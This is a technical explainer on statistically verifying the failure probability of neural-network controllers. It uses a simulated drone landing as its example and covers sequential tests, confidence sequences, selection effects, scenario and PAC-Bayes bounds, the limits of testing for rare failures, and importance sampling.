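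Suppose a failure probability p of 1% is acceptable and 2% is not, and the tester allows a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable controller and a 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable one. The score is the probability of the observed results if p = 2%, divided by their probability if p = 1%. It starts at 1. Each safe landing multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.990, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.01 = 2. The tester stops when the score falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, accepting the controller, or when it reaches 19, rejecting it.

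With no failures, acceptance takes

ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 290.02,

so 291 clean landings. Each failure doubles the score, and undoing that takes about 69 more landings, counting the failed one. A controller with one failure therefore needs 360 landings to pass, and one with two failures needs 429. Rejection takes at least five failures, and five are enough only if they come within about the first 56 landings.

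If Wald's test accepts a controller, we can claim that its failure probability p is below 2%, because a controller with p of 2% or more passes at most about 5% of the time. The zero-failure rule supports the same claim after 149 landings without a failure. Wald's test needs more landings than that when none fail, but a decent controller can still pass after a few failures.

A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs nearly 1,600 runs. Wald's test takes about 850 on average if p = 1%, about 680 if p = 2%, and just over 300 if p = 0.1%. Any single test can run for much longer than the average.

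The range between 1% and 2% is called the indifference region. If p = 1.5%, the test may accept or reject, and neither answer counts as an error. Zarei and colleagues chose Clopper-Pearson partly to avoid having to specify such a region. But a test that must always reach a decision cannot be reliable arbitrarily close to its threshold, so it is better to state the region's width. Budde and colleagues accept Wald's test as sound on that understanding.

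Wald's stopping limits are also slightly too loose to guarantee 95% confidence. A limit of 19 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. Limits of 20 and 1/20 guarantee the full 95% and raise the number of clean landings needed from 291 to 296.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test allows a look after every run because of a fact about fair bets. Suppose someone claims that p = q, and a gambler who doubts it starts with a stake of 1. Before each landing the gambler names a probability of failure. After the landing, the stake changes by the factor

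(probability the gambler gave to what happened) / (probability of it if p = q).

If the claim is true, this factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so the tester can check the stake after every landing and reject q as soon as it reaches 1/δ. In Wald's test, the claim is 1% and the gambler always names 2%.

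Running this bet against every possible q at once gives a confidence sequence. At any moment, it consists of the values of q that the gambler has not yet refuted. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true p never drops out, so the tester can stop at any time, for any reason, and resume later.

The gambler needs a rule for naming probabilities. One of the rules that Kueffner and colleagues use starts from a guess about p and updates it with each result. The quality of the guess affects how long the test takes, but never whether the guarantee holds. Here is what it costs to rule out every p of 1% or more with δ = 1%, if no landing fails:

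| Method | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 459 |
| Confidence sequence, first guess p ≈ 0.1% | 499 |
| Confidence sequence, first guess p ≈ 1% | 661 |
| Confidence sequence, first guess p = 50% | 1,161 |

With a first guess of about 1%, a test that can be stopped at any time needs 661 runs if there are no failures and 922 if there is one. A fixed test that allows one failure needs 662. A tester who knows the budget in advance and will not look at the results early should therefore use the fixed test.

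In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues reported that their approach needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, but for a harder problem. They study decision processes with unknown transition probabilities, where an algorithm has to learn the probabilities of many separate transitions and work out the best achievable strategy as it goes. They compared their approach with their own corrected reimplementation of a 2019 method, which used a cruder bound, allocated its error budget less efficiently and analysed the data in separate rounds. With confidence sequences, the algorithm can update its estimates after every sample and direct the next runs to where they are most useful.

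None of that helps with a finished controller, because it already fixes every action, and Kueffner and colleagues treat this as a different case. For the drone, the benefit of a confidence sequence is that you can stop testing at any point, but there is no reason to expect a 50-fold saving.

### How bad the failures are

A failure count doesn't measure how severe the failures are, so the tester can instead record a number for each run that does. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the safety property. They reverse its sign so that a higher number means a worse run. They test the method on a small racing car in a hallway and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the drone, touchdown speed is a good enough number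 to record.

One useful figure is the speed that at most 1% of landings exceed. Risk analysts call it the value-at-risk at the 99% level. The zero-failure rule provides a bound with no further work. After 459 landings, the tester notes the highest touchdown speed and can claim, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of future landings will be faster. The tester doesn't have to choose a speed limit beforehand. (Conformal prediction, which a later section uses to monitor live runs, relies on a similar ranking of past results.)

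To look at all speeds at once, the tester can use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW. For any speed v, let F(v) be the true share of landings at or below v, and F̂(v) the share in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|F̂(v) − F(v)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) for every v at the same time.

With 1,000 landings and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. If 2% of the sampled landings were faster than 1 metre per second, the true share is at most 6.3%, and the tester can bound the share for every other speed in the same way without increasing δ.

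The value-at-risk bound of Cleaveland and colleagues has a wider margin, 9.5 points for the same sample. To bound the speed that 10% of landings exceed, the tester would have to report the sixth-fastest of the 1,000 landings. If the tester fixes that one level in advance and uses an exact count, they can report roughly the 84th-fastest instead. DKW gives the wider margin when the tester divides δ over all possible sample sizes, as in the repair for early looks. The bound therefore remains valid whenever the tester stops, but its margin is wider than a test of fixed size needs.

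Value-at-risk gives no information about how fast the landings beyond it are. For that, Cleaveland and colleagues also bound the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst share of runs. This requires a known worst possible value, because the sample may have missed a rare and terrible landing. Suppose the drone can't hit the ground faster than 5 metres per second, and the tester wants to bound the average speed of the worst 10% of landings, again with 1,000 landings and 95% confidence. In one direction only, the DKW margin is 3.9 points. The tester therefore has to assume that 3.9% of all landings happen at 5 metres per second and fill the remaining 6.1% with the fastest observed landings. If those averaged 1.2 metres per second, the bound is

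(3.9 × 5 + 6.1 × 1.2) / 10 ≈ 2.7 metres per second.

Most of that figure is an allowance for landings that did not occur in the runs. If the worst possible speed were 10 metres per second, the bound would rise to 4.6 with the same data. More runs reduce this allowance, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

DKW also gives bounds on averages, such as the average landing time, if the values have known limits. Budde and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. Its interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and at best half as wide. In their experiments, it was narrower by a factor of 1.72 on average.

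### An interval for a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported how well language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If these episodes were independent draws from one distribution, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate would be about 51% to 71%.

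The benchmark consists of ten tasks with ten episodes each, and the tasks differ widely in difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of four of them (playing a toy piano, using an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal). No model got any laundry into the washing machine. On the other five tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes. Its overall success rate of 61% is therefore an average that depends on how many easy and hard tasks the designers included. Because they chose the tasks by hand, the average can't be taken as a success rate for household work in general.

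Hoeffding's version of the bound gives an interval of 47% to 75% for the average success rate over these ten tasks. It requires independent runs, but each run can have its own success probability, so the tasks don't have to be equally hard.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Before the scored episodes of each task, the model practised five times and wrote notes and code. All ten scored episodes started from copies of these files, so one piece of bad advice or one lucky discovery could shift all ten scores in the same direction. The interval therefore applies to the model with the particular notes it wrote. To learn how much the results vary between rounds of practice, Artificial Analysis would have to repeat the practice several times for each task.

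Ten episodes are very few for a single task. After ten successes in ten episodes on the toy piano, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and the bound applies only to the notes tested.

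## Testing controllers that are still being trained or chosen

The bounds in the previous section apply to a controller that is fixed before the first test run and stays the same throughout testing. Training breaks this condition because it changes the network in response to its runs. Choosing among finished networks by their test results breaks it too.

The zero-failure rule does not apply if an engineer trains the drone's network on 299 landings and keeps adjusting the weights until all 299 are safe. The rule gives p ≤ 1% with 95% confidence because a controller with p above 1% would complete 299 new landings safely less than 5% of the time. This engineer would have kept training until there were no failures, whatever p was. In the extreme case, the network memorises the right thrusts for those 299 combinations of start position and wind and crashes in all others, so p is practically 100%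 despite the perfect record.

### Choosing among candidates

Now suppose the engineer trains 20 networks, tests each on 299 fresh landings with δ = 5%, and deploys one that passes. If all 20 have p just above 1%, each passes with probability of about 5%. The chance that at least one passes is then

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Dividing δ among the tests solves this, as it does for repeated looks at one controller. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of the 20 tests has an error chance of 0.25%, the total is at most 5%. Each network then needs 597 clean runs instead of 299. The union bound doesn't require independent tests, so all 20 networks can fly the same 597 landings.

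| Candidates tested | Clean runs needed for each (ε = 1%, total δ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 20 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 |

In principle, an engineer could use the training runs themselves as the test by counting every network that training might have produced, because the number of runs needed grows slowly with that count. For real networks, the count is still too large. The Racetrack network described earlier has 5,769 weights, so at 32 bits per weight the engineer would need almost 13 million clean runs.

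The engineer needs fewer test landings if they pick a winner by any method and then test only the winner, on 299 new landings. This is one test of one fixed controller, so it can use all of δ. If the winner fails and the engineer tests the runner-up, the second test also needs a share of δ.

### Training curves pick the wrong network

Developers often choose a network from its training curve, which plots the average score against training time. Gros and colleagues used PyDSMC to check how well this works. The tool tests networks in environments that use Gymnasium, a standard interface for training. The interface has one function that starts a new run and another that carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the run is over. PyDSMC calls these functions repeatedly, with the network choosing the actions, so it doesn't need the formal model of the task that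 Deep Statistical Model Checking requires.

In fixed-run mode, the user sets a number of runs or a time limit, and the tool reports the width of the resulting interval. In sequential mode, the user sets the width, and the tool continues until the interval is narrow enough. Both modes use the unsound textbook methods by default, but the user can switch to sound ones. With these defaults, for a network that navigates a grid with moving obstacles, the tool gives a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 after rounding, much like the zero-width interval in the previous section.

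The team trained networks on Racetrack, a similar grid task and a simulated running robot. After every training step, they ran the network extra times only to measure its performance. The training curve mostly lay outside the 95% confidence interval for the measured score. In the two tasks where they compared the timing for a single training run, the network at the curve's peak was substantially worse than the best one measured. They explain that training deliberately includes random actions, that each point on the curve averages only a few runs, and that the network keeps changing while those runs accumulate. They found cases where the curve was a good guide, but they had to look for these and describe them as rare.

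These experiments concern average scores, but the same problem affects failure probabilities. Measuring every saved version and keeping the best also reintroduces the selection problem, so the engineer needs new runs to evaluate the chosen version.

### Feeding failures back into training

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make the sampling check part of training. They first use a simplified linear model to calculate an ellipsoid of start states from which a linear controller provably keeps the system stable and within its limits, as long as the model is accurate.

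They then train a neural network with an evolution strategy. The algorithm adds random noise to the weights to make one version of the network, subtracts the same noise to make another, and simulates both. After many such pairs, it moves the weights in the direction

g = (1/t) · Σ_s (h_s⁺ − h_s⁻) · ζ_s.

Here ζ_s is the noise in pair s, h_s⁺ and h_s⁻ are the scores of its two versions, and t is the number of versions tried. The score is the reward minus a penalty for breaking safety limits. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it works with any simulator.

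The network first trains on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a start state and a sequence of disturbances. Once it is safe in all of them, the check draws new scenarios, with ε and δ both at 1%. If the network breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward in any of them, the failed scenarios join the training set and training resumes. If the network passes, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the cycle. When the algorithm can't find a network that passes for the larger ellipsoid, it goes back to the last network that passed and stops extending that axis. It finishes when it can no longer extend any axis.

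The team tried this on Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on a quadrotor drone whose network sets the thrust of each rotor. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for Cartpole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these factors refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, both mean that the axes became about 57% longer on average. The quadrotor's factor would then be larger only because it has twelve state variables, while Cartpole has four.

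The larger regions also carry a weaker kind of guarantee, since up to 1% of starts may be unsafe. The original ellipsoid is only 0.45% of the enlarged quadrotor region, so a network could fail from every start in the original and still have p below 1% overall. The original region was therefore worth checking separately, and the new method passed there too.

They ran the same checks on four controllers trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. All four failed in both regions:

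| Violation probability found | Cartpole, original | Cartpole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with safety penalties | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |
| New method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

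The training scores of all four had levelled off at similar values, so they gave little warning of these failure rates. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the new method could learn from the failures the check found. It also ran on up to 1,000 processor cores, for 2.5 hours on Cartpole and 14.3 hours on the quadrotor, whereas the SAC controllers trained on a single core for about 4 and 10 hours respectively. Reinforcement learning might do much better with the same feedback and computing power.

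On real hardware, the team compared the linear controller with two versions of the new method, one of them trained with added sensor and motor noise. With the cart starting 28 centimetres from the target, the noise-trained network settled in 85 control steps (1.7 seconds), while the other network took 941 steps and the linear controller 967. In a flight cage, the noise-trained network followed the course most accurately, even with a powerful fan blowing at the drone. The linear controller failed in the fan test.

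The team also tried networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the check only for the original region. On the cart, the first-stage network trained without noise failed to balance the pole. Both first-stage quadrotor networks failed in a more detailed simulator. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that the size of the verified region indicates, before deployment, how good a controller is. The hardware trials are encouraging but too few to test the 1% figure, which would take hundreds of flights.

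### Repeated checks with the same δ

The method starts a new check after each round of retraining and each enlargement, so bad networks have many chances to pass by luck, but it doesn't divide δ among these checks. In *SMC-ES*, the earlier work it builds on, Curcio and colleagues use the full δ in every round and prove correctness with a theorem about a single check. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo restart the check "from scratch" each time and claim the same 99% confidence for the network that finally passes.

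If each check has a 1% chance of error, the chance of a false certificate can reach about 10% after ten checks and 63% after 100, so the proof doesn't support the stated confidence.

The practical damage is probably small, because only networks slightly above the limit have much chance of passing. If each check requires 459 clean runs, a network with p = 2% passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even after 100 checks, we could claim p ≤ 2% with 99% confidence.

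The original 1% claim may well hold too. Curcio and colleagues mention that a network must pass "well over 1000" scenarios in a row, more than twice the minimum. A network with p above 1% passes 1,000 in a row less than once in 23,000 attempts, so about 230 such checks would fit within a total δ of 1%. If the later work used equally long checks, its certificates are probably sound too, but confirming this would require a report of the number of checks and the number of runs in each.

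*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) accounts for repeated checks by giving later ones smaller shares of δ and more runs. With the shares 6δ/(π²k²) from the previous section, the first check needs 508 clean runs, the tenth 966 and the hundredth 1,425. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) also lets a check pass with up to a set number of failures. These methods work even though each new network depends on earlier failures, because every check draws its runs after the network is fixed.

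### Very small networks

Engineers often remove connections from a trained network or round its weights so that it fits on a small processor. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, point out that any guarantee for the original network does not apply to the altered one. They therefore trained tiny networks from the start, with two hidden layers of between 2 and 32 neurons each, using the same cycle of evolution strategy and sampling checks.

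For Cartpole, the method found a network that passed at all five sizes. For the quadrotor, it found one at three sizes with 50 decisions a second and at four sizes with 100, and only the smallest networks failed. When the network only had to correct a linear controller, all five sizes passed in every setting. On a microcontroller, the networks used 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and less than 2.6% of the time between decisions.

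The real drone gave a different ranking. The best network that controlled it alone completed the course, while the best one that corrected a linear controller crashed at both decision rates. Both had passed the check, and the type that crashed had the larger verified regions on average. This counts against using the size of the region to predict how well a controller will work in reality. Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which depended on a model that didn't match the real drone. (A later section covers such mismatches in general.)

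### The scenario approach

Some methods can certify a trained controller from its training data, without a separate test set. One of them, the scenario approach, comes from control engineering. An engineer who must choose d numbers, such as a controller's settings, draws N random scenarios and finds the best choice that is safe in all of them.

In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a bound on the violation probability p of that choice:

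P(p > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^{N−i}.

The theorem requires the problem to be convex and to have a single best solution. Convexity implies that any blend of two safe choices is also safe. The scenarios must be drawn independently, but they can come from any distribution.

Only a few scenarios determine the solution. A support scenario is one whose removal would change the solution. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains that a convex problem never has more than d support scenarios, however many scenarios the engineer draws. If the engineer draws one extra scenario, the old solution is unsafe in it only if that scenario is a support scenario of the enlarged set. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support scenarios, and each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the extra one, so the average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1). The theorem turns this average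 into a bound that holds with a stated confidence.

With d = 1, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. The claim about the highest touchdown speed in 459 landings is an example, because the engineer chooses a single number. With ten settings to choose and ε = δ = 1%, the engineer needs about 1,875 scenarios. The bound is exact if there are always d support scenarios. If there are fewer, it is too cautious, according to *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019).

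The approach suits controllers that plan by solving a convex problem, such as the one in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026). *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) extends it to some non-convex problems. Training a neural network is generally not convex, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Even if the theorem applied, the 5,769 weights of the Racetrack network would require nearly 600,000 scenarios.

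*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), from a group including Campi and Garatti, describes a newer method. The algorithm trains on a few examples, adds the unused example that the current model handles worst, and repeats until the model handles all the rest well enough. The bound depends on how many examples the algorithm adds rather than the number of weights, so even a large network can get a good bound if it learned from few examples.

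### PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", also covers neural networks. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply it to robots that learn from N example environments, such as obstacle courses. Their robot doesn't use one fixed controller but draws one at random from a probability distribution P. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a starting distribution P₀, called the prior. Training then changes P to reduce the failures. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever P training arrives at,

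p ≤ p̂ + √( (D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

Here p is the average failure probability in new environments, and p̂ is the average failure rate in the training environments. D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved P from the prior.

This resembles dividing δ among candidates. If the prior is spread evenly over 50 controllers and training picks one of them, D is ln 50, or about 3.9. Dividing δ by 50 adds the same ln 50 to the calculation of how many clean runs a test needs. With PAC-Bayes, the engineer can also give promising controllers more weight in the prior, which tightens the bound if training picks one of them.

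In simulated obstacle courses, a ground robot used 50 simple steering rules. With 1,000 training courses and δ = 1%, a sharper version of the theorem bounded its collision rate at 12.1%, and the actual rate on 100,000 new courses was about 8.8%. For a neural network that guided a robot arm, 2,000 training objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% at grasping new objects, and the measured rate was 82.0%. A small drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% completed 18 of 20 real flights. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but at 95% confidence it is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

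The guarantee covers the average over random draws of the controller, so an operator who draws one controller and keeps it may get one that collides more often than the average. With an average collision rate of 12.1%, nearly a quarter of the possible controllers could collide more than half the time. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical systems may need a fixed controller and leave extending the guarantee to that case for future work.

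### When a fresh test set is better

The results of Majumdar and colleagues also show that a fresh test set can give a tighter bound. The obstacle-course controller trained on only 100 courses had a collision rate of about 8.7%, as good as the one trained on 1,000. Testing it on the other 900 courses could have been expected to produce about 78 collisions. With that count, Clopper-Pearson gives an upper bound of about 11% at 99% confidence, slightly better than the 12.1% that PAC-Bayes gave with all 1,000 courses. For the robot arm, the test results alone support a success rate of at least 79%, compared with the guaranteed 70.6%, but the test required 1,000 extra objects.

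A fresh test set is better when new runs are easy to collect, as they usually are in a simulator. It works for any fixed network and requires neither a prior nor a convex problem. A test of 459 landings with ε = δ = 1% takes 229,500 control steps, less than a quarter of the million steps used to train each SAC controller.

Bounds from training data are more useful when the data are limited and the network needs all of them to learn. PAC-Bayes can also improve training. In the grasping experiment, the network succeeded with 82% of new objects when trained with the PAC-Bayes term and about 78% when trained without it.

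## Bounding failures too rare to see in ordinary runs

A strict target needs a large fresh test set. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 million landings without a failure. At the speeds assumed earlier, evaluating the network for that many simulated landings takes 17 to 69 days on one processor. A real drone that lands every two minutes would need more than 11 years.

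Aircraft have to meet much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of at most 10^-9 failures per hour for critical flight systems. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets this requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Showing by testing that a system meets it, again with 95% confidence, takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

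### The case against testing alone

Also in 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined a similar target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies of the system running nonstop, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For the six programs whose data they used, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They made an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

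Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches 50%.

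*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough for those.

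The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. But its cars drove those miles after deployment. The RAND calculation for deaths also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep updating theirs.

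### What else can count as evidence

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) let the engineer state a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. They then assume the least favourable case that fits this belief, which puts the remaining 10% probability on the car being only just worse than a human.

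The odds that the car is the good one start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to roughly double them. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because the good car would do so 99% of the time and the bad car 47% of the time. An engineer who starts with only 10% confidence that the car is the good one needs 476 million miles without a death, more than RAND asked for.

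The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A good track record is harder to use. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, a process that has succeeded n times out of n should succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products, all shown to have met the same extreme target.

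In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that operating logs can support dangerously optimistic claims if they record a failure but not its type, for example whether a safety monitor braked unnecessarily or failed to brake. This can happen even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously. They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release vehicles in stages, so that few are on the road while there is little evidence.

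Another reply is that simulated hours can be accumulated quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate and objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit. They agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The drone's network calls run 5 to 20 times faster than real time, so 10,000 processors could simulate 3 billion flight hours in about two to seven years, not counting the time needed to compute the physics. By then, though, the main doubt is whether the test software is right. A bug in the rule that labels landings as safe could hide every failure, however many runs the tester adds.

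### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a strong gust hits one landing in 1,000, and the network crashes in 1% of those landings and no others. Then p, the failure probability, is one in 100,000. Ordinary testing uses 99.9% of its runs on landings that cannot fail.

The tester instead picks a second distribution over runs, called the proposal, in which half the landings have a strong gust. Call the real path measure P and the proposal Q. Each run x gets a weight, also called the likelihood ratio,

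W(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

| Landing | Share in reality | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gust | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| No strong gust | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

Now let U(x) be 1 if run x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The estimate is the average of weight times score over the n test runs:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ_i W(x_i) · U(x_i).

To see why this is right on average, start from the definition of p, then multiply and divide by Q:

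p = Σ_x P(x) · U(x) = Σ_x Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · U(x) = Σ_x Q(x) · W(x) · U(x).

The tester estimates the last sum, which is the average of W·U when runs come from Q. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every n, as long as Q gives a positive probability to every unsafe run that can happen under P.

The tester can compute the weight without knowing anything about the network. Each run's probability is a product, so the factors the tester didn't change cancel in the ratio, leaving only the changed ones, in this case those for the gust.

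Of 10,000 test landings, about 5,000 have a gust, and about 50 of those crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 14%. Ordinary testing would need 5 million landings for the same precision.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the drone has a second weakness that nobody knows about. Low sun sometimes dazzles its camera, and this causes a crash in four out of 100,000 landings, all without a strong gust. The true p is now five in 100,000.

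The proposal makes dazzled-landing crashes half as common as they are in reality. In 10,000 test landings the expected number is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance of seeing none. The tester then reports a crash rate of 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000. This estimate is a fifth of the true value, and the interval is far too narrow. In the other 18% of tests, usually one such crash occurs, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, about four times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible tests, but the result of any single test is likely to be far off.

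Standard diagnostics check that the weights of all runs, safe ones included, average about 1, that the effective sample size, (ΣW)² / ΣW², is not tiny compared with n, and that no single run contributes most of the estimate. These checks are good at catching a proposal that changes too much. Suppose gusts can occur at any of the 500 steps, with probability 1% per step in reality and 5% in the test. A typical test landing has 25 gusts and a weight of about one in a billion. A landing with five gusts, typical of reality, has a weight of about 235,000 but almost never comes up in the test. In 10,000 runs the average weight would usually be far below 1, so the tester would know something was wrong.

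The dazzled camera passes all these checks. The weights average 1, the effective sample size is about 5,000, and the 50 crashes all count equally. Weights can't reveal a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of both unstable weights and missed failure types.

Repeating the whole test helps more. Ten repeats have an 86% chance of including at least one with a dazzled landing, and that repeat's estimate would stand out at about 20 times the others. Using different proposals also helps, as does adding a batch of ordinary runs.

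### Error bars and guaranteed bounds

The error bar in the example relies on the same normal approximation as the textbook interval, so it isn't sound, and a sample that has missed a failure type gives no warning of this. One way to get an upper bound that holds for the actual n uses the largest weight M that any unsafe run could have:

p = Σ_x Q(x) · W(x) · U(x) ≤ M · q,

where q is the failure probability in the test. The tester can bound q with Clopper-Pearson or the zero-failure rule and multiply by M.

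If the tester can prove that only landings with a strong gust fail, M is 0.002. Showing that p is at most one in a million then requires showing that q is at most 0.05%, which takes 5,990 test landings without a failure instead of 3 million.

Without such a proof, a landing with no strong gust might fail too, and its weight is 1.998. The tester can bound the two kinds of failure separately, using half of δ for each. Given the 50 crashes in gusts, failures of that kind contribute at most 1.3 in 100,000. No other crashes occurred in the 10,000 runs, so the other kind contributes at most 74 in 100,000. The guaranteed bound is then about 0.075%, which is looser than the 0.03% that 10,000 ordinary landings without a failure would have given.

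This holds for any proposal, not only the one in the example. The weights average 1 over all test runs, so some runs have a weight of 1 or more, and a failure could be among them. If the tester knows the controller only as a black box, no proposal can give a much stronger guarantee than plain testing. Large reductions in the number of test runs depend on knowing something about where failures cannot occur.

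A common safeguard is to draw a share λ of the runs from the real distribution P. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which keeps a single run from dominating the estimate and makes finite-sample bounds possible. This requires choosing the distribution once per run, because choosing separately at each of 500 steps allows weights of up to (1/λ)^500. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee for a related problem, certifying a set of start states from which the system should stay safe.

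### Learning a proposal

The ideal proposal distribution would sample only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Building this distribution requires already knowing p, but an algorithm can try to approximate it.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The method needs a measure of how dangerous each run was, and they used the shortest time to collision during the run. The algorithm samples runs, keeps the most dangerous ones (usually between 1% and 20%), shifts the proposal towards them, taking their weights into account, and then samples again. The first rounds may contain no crashes, but near misses still shift the proposal towards runs where a crash is more likely.

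The experiment used a complete driving system, with deep networks that steer from simulated camera images, on a multi-lane highway. The other cars imitated human drivers in traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation. The proposal distribution could change how those drivers behaved and where every car started. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. This helps, but even at 20 times the ordinary rate, a one-in-a-million event would appear only about once in 50,000 runs.

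Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that learning focused on the critical ones. Evaluating a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving. Changing behaviour only at critical moments also limits how much the importance weights vary, because every unchanged step contributes a factor of 1.

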